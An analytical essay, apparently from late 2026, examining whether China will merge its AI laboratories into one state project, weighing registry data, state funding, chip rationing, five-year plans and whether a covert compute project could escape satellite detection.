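The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, lists what might lead Beijing to take harder measures:

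- a laboratory that becomes indispensable and resists state guidance;
- a serious cyber, biological or political incident;
- a war or acute crisis, for example over Taiwan;
- loss of control over compute, for example through clusters abroad;
- American or allied laboratories crossing a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.

The last is perhaps the most important, and it is close to what happens in AI 2027. The article predicts that Beijing would respond first with tighter licensing, control over who gets compute and direct instructions, and would seize a company only if these failed. Someone who forecasts a merger can agree with most of that. A government that decides who gets chips and tells researchers what to work on could achieve much of what the fictional merger does without buying a share. It is harder to explain why leaders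 in a hurry would combine the laboratories, since a reorganisation would disrupt them just when the leaders wanted results.

### What American laboratories say about themselves

American companies may be helping to persuade Beijing that Chinese laboratories are national assets. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was skilled at finding software flaws, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The US government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Heads of American laboratories have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has published a scenario for 2028 in which tighter export controls preserve the American lead and democracies set the rules. Some Chinese analysts have already concluded that these companies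 belong to an American national-security project, and an official in Beijing could reasonably do the same.

That conclusion would give Beijing reasons to guard model weights, watch researchers' travel and demand cooperation with the military. None of this requires a merger, and the United States has drawn closer to several competing laboratories without combining them. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese laboratories were deeply involved in military work. It also reports that Mythos was the main reason a dialogue on governing frontier models was up for discussion when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, a much milder response than the one in AI 2027. People who expect a merger can answer that the United States can support several national champions because each has enough chips to train at the frontier, while China may have enough for only one. If that is right, rivalry with the United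 States makes the decision more urgent, but the shortage of chips is still the reason to choose a merger over other kinds of control.

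## The case that Chinese AI will stay divided among rivals

People who doubt that Beijing will merge its AI effort point out that many companies build models in China, most of them private, and that the regulator keeps clearing new models. In *China's AI Landscape*, published by ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian analysed more than 6,000 records, up to November 2025, from the registry in which developers must file generative AI before offering it to the public. Her subtitle calls the industry "a free-for-all, not a central plan".

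### What the registry contains

The registry's public entries include the company's name, its province and a description of the tool, as Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* explains. Researchers can therefore use it to count developers too small to attract attention any other way, although officials did not set it up to measure the industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) names information control as a central goal of the rules behind the registry.

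Qian used two of the registry's datasets and left out a third, which covers older technology such as recommendation algorithms. One of the two covers models, which she divided into those the filer had developed, by training from scratch or adapting an open model, and those it had only deployed, by using someone else's model unchanged. The other covers individual functions that generate text, images, video or audio, and she used it to see what the leading developers are building. Most of her 6,000 records are probably functions. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the regulator counted only 748 services with a completed national filing and 435 registered applications from April 2024 to the end of 2025.

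Private companies, including Alibaba, the education company TAL and Tesla, have filed most of the models in both groups since 2023. Among state-owned companies, Qian found seven models from the computer maker Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Universities and government offices mostly build for narrow purposes. For example, Tongji University's civil engineers made CivilGPT, and an office in Guangxi made a model for legal cooperation with Southeast Asia. State bodies have become more active, but Qian still considers them secondary. She sees a wave of developers that entered the registry in mid-2023 as one possible sign of central coordination.

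Given these findings, Beijing probably couldn't build a leading laboratory from state institutions alone. The findings don't contradict AI 2027, in which the merged effort is built around a private company.

Qian also found that the leading developers specialise. DeepSeek and Moonshot are in the minority that concentrate on large general models for text. Alibaba's filings lean towards online shopping and Tencent's towards entertainment, and all four big platforms offer "virtual humans", computer-generated hosts that sell goods on livestreams. If the companies' work overlaps so little, combining it would save less.

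This part of her case has weakened since. In June 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang 2026) described Chinese developers pushing further into massive general models. In September, Alibaba announced that it would build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The registry could not have revealed this trend because it usually lists a family of models only once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share an entry. A planner might want to stop several companies from spending scarce chips on similar giant models.

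The number of entries is also an unreliable measure of how much serious work is being done. Local governments pay companies up to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) per filing, and Qian suspects that some companies filed only for the money. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which introduced an earlier dataset that she partly built on, warns that its data may contain small errors because its author checked only a sample. Errors of that size would not change the finding that private companies dominate.

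A more serious problem is that every filing counts the same. Gradient Flow put the number of companies in the registry at about 2,353 in April 2025. A merger like the one in AI 2027 would combine perhaps half a dozen of them and hardly change the totals. The registry is therefore good evidence that the state does not run Chinese AI as a whole, but weak evidence about the few companies that might build AGI.

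### The Skeptic

The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate also describes how the officials who would have to merge those few companies responded when the Politburo called for the development of general AI in 2023. The industry ministry included general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters about a hundred times larger. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own AGI plans, but the details stressed uses such as healthcare, city management and self-driving cars.

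The Believer thinks that DeepSeek's success changed this, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Skeptic points out that hardware makers, including Huawei and BYD, had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang's discussion with Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report, which then promoted the use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. The Skeptic also notes that Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for the regulator to finish its rules and approve a public release. A government that believed it was in a race to AGI would probably have moved faster.

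Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reach a similar conclusion in The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers think current methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of a large investment in a Manhattan-type project. They also point to a law of April 2025 that promises private companies stronger protection of their rights, which would be an odd step if the government were about to take over the most successful ones. But the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 showed how quickly the leadership can turn on private companies, and the new law would not necessarily prevent another.

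Policy still favoured industrial use at the end of 2026. At a press conference in December, the industry ministry said that more than 30% of large industrial firms were using AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*). The ministry also promised support for research on chips, basic algorithms and brain-inspired AI, so the press conference could also be evidence for Johnson's view that Beijing wants both wide use and AGI.

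The Skeptic's argument about money has held up less well. In early 2025 the Skeptic could point out that Alibaba and Tencent had put only $341 million into Zhipu, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI, and that no big Chinese start-up, except possibly DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. By 2026 Moonshot was raising money at an $18 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. In October, Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing.

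Chinese investors are now willing to bet on AI laboratories, which the Skeptic doubted. But they are betting on separate ones, which supports the view that the industry will stay divided. New rivals are also still arriving. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the tech industry that have begun building their own models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

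China seems to apply its doctrine of national mobilisation most fully to chips. The Decoder reports that Xi has called for a "whole nation" effort to make the country's semiconductor supply chain independent. This is reasonable for a government that sees the chip shortage as the main obstacle, since merging AI developers would only redistribute the chips China already has.

### Several races

*China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) explains why Chinese companies might have little use for a single giant project. It describes them as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, because they are short of chips and money and Beijing encourages it.

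Alibaba and others store the numbers in a model with fewer digits, which can halve the memory it needs. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, though DeepSeek probably had far less compute. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese companies also run growing fleets of robotaxis and have released phone agents that can order food or book tickets. Merging the companies would help most with the largest training runs and much less with downloads, phones and robotaxis, where companies benefit from having their own customers and factories.

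Efficiency weakens the scarcity argument but does not defeat it, because a merged laboratory could use the same methods on many more chips. Some of the efficiency may also come from American models. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of the Chinese results, but Chinese laboratories will need more compute of their own if American companies manage to stop it.

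Brookings notes that Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chip industry, even after the United States loosened its controls on the chip. Leaders who expected AGI within a year or two would have wanted every chip they could get, so Beijing seems to be planning for a longer contest.

In December 2026 Qian, by then at the research institute GovAI, argued that outsiders mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. She was responding to Americans who oppose slowing AI development because China might catch up, and she did not discuss a merger. But much of the evidence for a merger consists of plans and resolutions, and she thinks foreigners often misread central policy documents as descriptions of what China can already do. Johnson, for example, expects the state to make DeepSeek share its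 data because of a 2025 plan. Someone who accepts Qian's argument would want evidence that DeepSeek is actually sharing it.

Her examples also cast doubt on how many resources a merger would bring together. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. A merger could pool data that Chinese companies now have little incentive to exchange, but Qian says that progress increasingly depends on specialised data for the later stages of training, and China's industry for making such data is at an early stage. She also cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, where Beijing can't give them orders.

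Some of this could persuade Beijing to merge its laboratories. If China is further behind than Americans fear, its leaders may feel more pressure to try something drastic.

### Present policy and future crises

Almost all of this evidence describes what Beijing is doing now. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke limit their claim to the present, writing that China is "not presently racing towards AGI". In AI 2027, the merger follows a sudden change of mind by China's leadership, which surveys of current policy can't rule out.

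The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" because Beijing promoted AI heavily and regulated it very little. Anyone extrapolating from that period would have missed the crackdown that followed, but China's AI companies stayed separate throughout.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how Beijing might respond after Anthropic's Mythos shows how dangerous a model can be. In one scenario, Beijing licenses models more strictly and tests their hacking ability. In another, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang implies that laboratories should share breakthrough models with ministries and large companies before release. Neither response requires merging the laboratories. Both scenarios are invented, like AI 2027, so they show only that a writer can imagine an alarmed government responding without a merger.

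Beijing is making the companies easier to control. The Decoder reports that Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and that China's securities regulator has signalled that companies registered abroad may find it harder to get approval to go public. Moonshot and StepFun, another model start-up, were considering moving their legal registration to China, and StepFun had begun. These steps have ordinary explanations, but they would also remove some legal complications if Beijing ever wanted to combine the companies.

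### Could Beijing hide a merged project?

The registry would not contain a secret project because, as Qian notes, it leaves out military research, other work that never reaches the public, and companies' internal systems. Someone who expects a merger could therefore argue that it has already begun in secret. Beijing would then have to hide the chips, electricity and people involved.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can use cooling equipment to reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e. Smaller sites may go undetected. In AI 2027, the zone at Tianwan draws 2 gigawatts in February 2027, 200 times that threshold. To hide the zone's 2 million H100e, Beijing would have to split them among at least 200 sites too small to find reliably, and would lose the advantage of having the chips in one place.

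Beijing could try to disguise a large site, for example by putting it inside a steelworks that already has a heavy power supply, though the site would still need unusual cooling. It could also build underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that detection methods may not distinguish a buried data centre from other underground construction, and that a reactor like those on aircraft carriers could secretly supply up to a few hundred megawatts. At 1 kilowatt per H100e, the rate implied by AI 2027, 200 megawatts would run about 200,000 H100e. That is enough for a serious laboratory, but only about 7% of the compute ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use in April 2026.

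Chips are easier to hide than the power they need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through channels that leave records. That argument is weaker for China, which has hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips and makes others itself. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

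The best evidence that China can keep a large technical project secret comes from chip-making. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* revealed in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips early that year. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* describes a classified effort involving thousands of engineers, with Huawei coordinating state institutes and private companies. Some recruits used false names inside the secure site. Beijing could plausibly arrange similar secret cooperation among AI companies.

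But the prototype fitted on one factory floor, and many of the engineers who built it had recently retired from the Dutch company ASML, so few outsiders would have missed them. The best AI researchers work for companies that publish papers and release new models every few months, so their absence would be noticeable, especially if several laboratories went quiet at once. Z.ai and MiniMax have also sold shares in Hong Kong, and their investors would ask what had happened. Beijing could attract less notice by moving only a few people. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian.

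The merger described in AI 2027 would be hardest to detect in its early stages, before anyone has relocated. Satellite images can show where Alibaba's data centres are, but not whose model is running inside. The lack of any public sign of a merger is therefore much stronger evidence against a secure zone with millions of chips than against the first steps towards one.

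## The case that the state will steer firms without merging them

Some scholars of China's economy accept much of the evidence on both sides: the state has strong leverage over AI companies, and the companies compete fiercely. They see this competition as part of how the state governs. In their view, Beijing builds shared infrastructure, sets priorities, and controls much of the money, chips and people that the companies need, but leaves the companies to build the models.

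### Infrastructural statecraft and managed pluralism

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, takes her main image from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." She calls the state's role "infrastructural statecraft". The state helps design several layers (energy, geography, hardware, talent and platforms), then invites firms to compete on top of them. She uses "managed pluralism" to describe this competition on a stage that the state both builds and governs.

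Official policy treats servers and power plants as one category of "new infrastructure", so planners develop large groups of data centres together with wind and solar bases in the northwest, nuclear stations on the coast and upgraded coal plants in the centre. For chips, the state gives Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic makers tax breaks and a guaranteed minimum level of demand, partly by telling state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. Yu counts talent as infrastructure too, because the state plans and subsidises it through measures such as university quotas that favour computer science and compulsory AI lessons in schools.

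These layers don't have to belong to a single model builder. Alibaba and Moonshot can both buy Huawei's chips and recruit from the same pool of graduates. AI 2027 put its secure zone beside a coastal nuclear station, but Yu describes such stations as part of a system that many state and private companies profit from.

Yu describes how the system works in 2026. To use her account as a forecast, a reader also needs a reason to think that Beijing would keep the system if AGI seemed close.

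### Why a government might want rivals

*China scaling AI like platform company* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares the Chinese state to a company like Apple, which sets the rules of its App Store and lets developers compete for customers. Yang studies operations at London Business School, and Zhang is a law professor at the University of Southern California. In *The Platform State*, a Sinica podcast recorded in mid-2026, they argue that this approach solves a problem that cripples central planning. Officials don't know which firm or design will succeed, but they can find out by supporting many private firms. The country gains lower costs and faster learning, even when the firms make little profit.

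The method is wasteful. Too many firms enter and cut prices until most have to leave. More than 400 electric-car makers have left the market since 2018, and over 140 companies now make humanoid robots. The government sometimes has to restrain the competition it encouraged, for example by requiring companies to pay their suppliers within 60 days.

This argument is most convincing while nobody knows how to build AGI, because separate laboratories can then try different methods. It would weaken if one method clearly worked and the main obstacle was compute, because five companies repeating the same training run would use up scarce chips and teach officials very little. Unlike the cost of making cars, the cost of frontier training has also been growing several-fold a year, so China may be able to afford fewer rivals each year.

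So far, Beijing has little reason to think that competition has failed. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* cites Stanford's count of 35 notable Chinese models and 59 American ones in 2025. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on independent tests. Chinese developers achieved these results while following rules on content, training data and the labelling of AI-generated material.

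The state's investment in DeepSeek is harder to interpret. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) reports that a national AI fund supplied about 1 billion of the 51 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in June and was the only outside investor to receive voting rights. In *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, Zhang (2026) calls it naive to see this simply as support for a national champion. She thinks Beijing wants DeepSeek to develop its models in closer coordination with Chinese chipmakers. Her explanation is plausible because the fund's share was small and the founder kept about 84% of the control. But The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a much larger round in October. Zhang's explanation will become less convincing if the state keeps buying into DeepSeek and neglects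 its rivals.

Companies also do some of the steering themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* argues that private companies often passively resist orders, but that technology firms adjust their investments and public statements to state goals in advance to survive. In a possible example from November 2026, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had each released models with weaker hacking abilities after the commerce ministry drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. The companies may have had their own reasons, since American developers had been restricting such abilities for months, and Z.ai had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model in August, before the ministry acted. Whatever their reasons, these rivals made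 similar changes while keeping separate laboratories.

The middle view can make the state sound gentler than it is. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* describes a government that acts as investor, regulator and customer in "non-coercive ways". That description was always generous, and it fits 2026 badly. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at private firms need permission to go abroad, and that the spouses and children of some now need it too. Beijing has long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists. But Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, doubts that the state manages competition very closely. He sees Beijing struggling to impose order on 5,100 AI firms and unable to fully control their price wars and poaching.

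### Four degrees of coordination

These analysts all describe some form of coordination, which can mean anything from a meeting to a merger. Coordination can be divided into four degrees according to how much the companies give up.

With exchange of information, companies tell officials or one another what they are doing but keep their own staff, chips and models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Companies also share technical information with each other. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that more than ten chipmakers had adapted their products to a new SenseTime model by the day of its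 release in November, so they presumably saw the model beforehand. Sharing a model with chipmakers before release is much easier than sharing training methods with direct competitors, as DeepSeek would have to do in the first stage of AI 2027's merger.

When the state allocates chips, officials decide how many each company gets, and the company decides what to train on them. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies had to tell officials how many H200s they needed and why, and that the total for all of them might be below 200,000. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) describes the planning commission approving each purchase. It also reports a leaked, unconfirmed transcript according to which DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000, out of about 750,000 for all companies.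 If the transcript is accurate, China's most famous laboratory got 8% of what it asked for and about 2% of the total. That looks like rationing among many firms, whereas 80% of new chips go to the zone in AI 2027. In 2025, RAND had already criticised the allocation of chips to Chinese companies as inefficient.

In a joint training project, several companies build one model together but remain separate. For example, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek might each lend a few hundred engineers and a block of chips to train a large base model, which each would then turn into its own products. AI 2027 describes a similar arrangement at the end of 2026. The companies would have to show their methods to rivals and agree on who owns the weights. They would also need to decide whose engineers lead, which rationing chips would not settle.

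A full merger would put the staff, chips and model work of the leading laboratories under one command. For example, Moonshot's researchers would work for a manager from DeepSeek, and there would be no separate successor to Kimi. The companies' shareholders and internet businesses could stay unchanged, as they seem to in AI 2027, so a change of ownership is a poor test of whether a merger has happened.

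| Degree | If Beijing merges the effort | If rivals stay divided | If the state steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Companies share research secrets | Companies file with regulators and guard their methods | Officials consult companies regularly, and chipmakers work with model builders |
| Allocation of chips | Most new chips go to one project | Companies get most chips through their own deals | Officials ration scarce chips among several companies |
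| Joint training projects | A short stage on the way to a merger | Rare, and only where companies choose them | Possible for limited goals |
| Full merger | Yes, by about mid-2027 in AI 2027 | No | No, unless an emergency changes the leaders' minds |

### How steering could become a merger

The exception for emergencies matters because Beijing could use the controls it already has over companies to force them together. Suppose an American company pulled far ahead and China's leaders wanted one very large training run. The officials who approve chip purchases could approve them for a single company. Its rivals would run short of chips and might join its project. Travel rules would make it harder for their researchers to leave for jobs abroad, and state funds could buy out investors who objected. Each step would look like a slightly stricter version of what Beijing already does, and Beijing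 might never announce a merger.

But most of these powers let officials refuse something, such as a purchase, a trip or an export licence. Beijing can use them to deprive a laboratory of what it needs, but not to choose its training method or make its engineers explain their work to competitors. Merging the AI firms would probably require a body like the bomb programme's special committee. The state's vote at DeepSeek doesn't give it that kind of control, because the founder can outvote everyone else.

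Rationing also doesn't cover the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and James reports that most of the H200s each company may buy must stay outside mainland China. It would be strange for Beijing to accept that condition if it were preparing to gather its best chips at one site.

The chip shortage is the pressure most likely to change policy, and on 16 November 2026 Washington tightened its controls again. Until then, Beijing had encouraged companies to cope with the shortage separately. The Business Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The documents show officials promoting distillation, which any company can do alone, to make AI cheaper to use in factories. But they mostly reflect the shortage before the new controls, and distillation can't fully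 reproduce a leading model or remove the need for compute. If the new controls work, Beijing may find that separate companies can no longer keep up.

### What would count against the middle view

Almost any news from China can be made to fit the middle view that the state will steer firms without merging them. New state funds and crackdowns can be read as steering, new start-ups and price wars as pluralism, and even a joint training project would fit. Anyone who holds this view should therefore say in advance what evidence would show it was wrong.

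Three developments would count strongly in favour of a merger:

- one project gets more than half of the chips that officials allocate, for several quarters in a row;
- Beijing creates a body that can give the laboratories orders about their research;
- several leading companies stop training their own frontier models, and their researchers move to a common project.

The middle view could also be wrong because Beijing has less influence over companies than supporters of that view think. Officials might stop vetting chip purchases, or companies might get most of their compute through smuggling and foreign data centres anyway. Companies might also ignore national priorities without losing money, chips or permission to release their models. In any of these cases, "managed" would be the wrong word, and the forecast of lasting rivalry would be more accurate.

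The number of companies is a less reliable sign of a state-led merger. If only three Chinese firms were still building frontier models in 2028, the cause might be a market shake-out like the one that eliminated many electric-car makers. In a shake-out, the failed companies' chips and researchers would go to several firms, while in a merger the state would direct them to one.

To be useful, the middle view needs to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, it could predict that at the end of 2027 at least three Chinese companies will each be training their own frontier models, and that officials will still be rationing the best chips among them. AI 2027 contradicts the first part, since its merger is complete by the middle of that year. The second part would be wrong if the government had stopped rationing by then.

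### Five questions that divide the forecasts

The choice between the three views depends mostly on five questions:

1. **What has the central government done?** A merger would need orders to the laboratories and a concentration of chips. If Beijing is only steering, its measures should apply to several companies and leave them to run their own research. People who expect lasting rivalry think central plans often have little effect on what companies do.
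2. **What do local governments want?** Provinces and cities that have paid for their own AI companies may not want to lose them to a national project. Anyone forecasting a merger has to believe that Beijing would override them.
3. **Would rivals cooperate?** The companies compete for customers and researchers, and they would have to reveal methods that give them an advantage. Steering doesn't require them to do so.
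4. **Can the chips and staff be joined?** If chips from different makers and places can't work together efficiently, a merged laboratory would have much less usable compute than the national total suggests.
5. **Would joining them pay?** Larger training runs might be worth the loss of independent ideas and the months of disruption. If not, leaders who care a great deal about AGI could still decide to keep the companies apart.

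## What the central government has done to coordinate AI firms

Beijing can influence AI companies through commands, funding, licensing and encouragement. A merger would require commands. In the public record up to December 2026, the central government has directed its commands on AI mainly at organisations the state already owns. Private model builders such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have received funding, permissions, refusals and a great deal of encouragement.

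### Commissions and plans

The Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, is the most likely source of an order for AI firms to merge. It works with little publicity. According to Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, the public learned that Ding ran it when the state news agency Xinhua mentioned his title in a report on a speech to scientists.

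In his public statements in 2026, Ding set a general direction but gave companies no instructions. Speaking as the commission's director in January, he urged self-reliance and steady progress, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). In July he told members of the national academies that China should use the new whole-nation system to secure key technologies, with pooled resources and closer work between central and local government (Xinhua's *丁薛祥在两院院士大会第二次全体会议上强调* (2026)). The July speech used the language of mobilisation, but he was addressing state scientists and the officials who manage them. No newer Party body for AI is publicly known.

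The AI+ guideline of August 2025 is mostly about the use of AI. It targets 70% penetration for AI devices and agents in 2027 and 90% in 2030, according to Mint. HK01's *內地將｢科學智能｣寫入新質生產力文件 進入AI重塑科研範式階段* (2026) reports that science and technology come first among the guideline's six priority actions, and that a new central document on productive forces has since added the use of AI in research. In January 2026 eight departments issued a plan for manufacturing. Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026) reports that the plan aims for a guaranteed supply of core AI technologies by 2027 and the deployment of three to five general-purpose models. That would be far fewer models than China has now, but the government would presumably have set a target of one if it were planning a single national model.

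The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, identifies the passages closest to a national AGI effort. The government will "explore" developing AGI and building ultra-large computing clusters. It will also assemble national collections of training data and coordinate work on models, chips, cloud services and applications. The word "explore" doesn't commit the government to a date or a budget, and Triolo thinks five-year plans have long been closer to high-level guidance than to planning.

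One passage in the plan suggests that a merger is less likely. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, writes that the plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" on state-funded technology projects, letting them choose the technical approach, their partners and how to spend the money. It also gives them more say in national decisions about major projects. Murphy finds the plan short on specifics, so both the promised autonomy and the exploration of AGI may amount to little.

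The plan does push for a different kind of concentration. Many state firms and government offices run their own small data centres and compete for the same scarce chips. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, cites a state-backed estimate that cloud adoption is about 28% in China, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, and attributes the gap to these separate data centres. She interprets the plan's support for public cloud services as an attempt to move these users to large providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. If it works, more of China's compute will be in big data centres, but several competing companies will own them.

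### Orders to state-owned firms

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees and can direct the companies owned by the central government, which include none of China's leading model builders. At a meeting in February 2026, SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, said that the centrally owned companies should become key providers of computing infrastructure for AI (Ren 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*).

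In the same week, central state firms formed a consortium on embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines). The consortium works under SASAC's guidance and includes private companies, universities and research institutes, according to CGTN's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026). Its priorities include shared datasets and core technologies across the industry. This is the clearest recent case of Beijing organising joint technical work between state and private AI developers. However, unlike frontier language models, robotics has state-owned customers and factories to build around.

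The government also created a company, China National Data Group, to pool national data now divided by region and industry. Ding attended its launch on 20 October 2026 in Xiong'an, the new city near Beijing that Xi has promoted. SASAC supervises the group, and state telecoms and power companies back it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026), a Russian report, says that Ding called the group's creation a strategic decision at the highest level and asked companies to cooperate. It also says that the group had not yet disclosed its projects or its rules of access.

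In AI 2027, the merged companies share datasets as well as chips and algorithms. A national data company could handle the sharing of datasets, and the company's backers suggest that state firms' data will come first. The National Data Administration, the government's policy body for data, had trouble even listing what data private companies hold.

### Public money

The $8.2 billion national AI fund covers the whole industry, from chips to robots, so only part of it can reach companies that build models. Beijing has also announced a guidance fund, which invests public money alongside private money in favoured industries. The Wire China puts it at 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion). Enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* reports estimates, cited by the New York Times, that older state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. American private investors put $285 billion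 into AI in 2025.

State-linked investors took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data reported by the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos in *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). These counts show how often the state takes part, but not how much of each deal it funds. Foreign investors' share of Chinese venture deals by value fell from 54.8% in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

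In May 2026 the state's main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, was in talks to invest in DeepSeek. Rzeczpospolita's *Pekin pompuje miliardy w AI. Powstaje nowy technologiczny czempion* notes that the fund raised $47 billion for its third phase in 2024 and had until then invested almost entirely in chip factories, memory makers and equipment. Reports differ on what followed. Ekonomim's *Nvidia ambargosuna Huawei yanıtı* reports that the Big Fund held a stake by September, while CIW named a national AI fund as the state investor in June's round and reported that it contributed about 1 billion yuan.

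By either account the state's share was small. In July the luggage maker Anhui Korrun disclosed that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). At that price, 1 billion yuan would buy less than 0.3% of DeepSeek. The fund invested nearly three times as much as the state, yet only the state received a vote. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control by leading the round himself, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). He also repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI.

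The Information puts DeepSeek's October round at nearly $16 billion, about twice the size of the national AI fund. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, and if they received voting rights, the state's influence may have grown. But the state has also helped fund DeepSeek's rivals. Jawa Pos lists Moonshot and StepFun among the start-ups that raised hundreds of millions of dollars from state and private investors. The simpler explanation for funding several rivals is that officials don't know which one will succeed, though they might also invest in all of them to make a planned merger easier.

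### Chips

Beijing has the most control over AI companies when they buy foreign chips. The planning commission approves purchases of Nvidia's H200 company by company, so it can decide which laboratories get the best hardware that China can legally import. When supply is short enough, this licensing works much like allocation.

A second policy favours Chinese chips. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes this emphasis as fairly recent, since earlier official documents called for international cooperation. Officials have told state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia, which is close to an order, but they influence private companies more through subsidies and persuasion. RAND found that Beijing was paying two chip designers, Denglin and Moore Threads,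 to develop alternatives to Nvidia's CUDA software, and was promoting Huawei's and Baidu's programming frameworks over American ones.

Some private companies also plan to use domestic chips. In September 2026, JD Cloud, the cloud business of an online retailer, and Moore Threads announced plans for a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) describes it as the first of that size at a leading Chinese cloud company. The two companies plan to sell the capacity to firms in many industries, which would be surprising if Beijing were reserving most new chips for a single AGI project.

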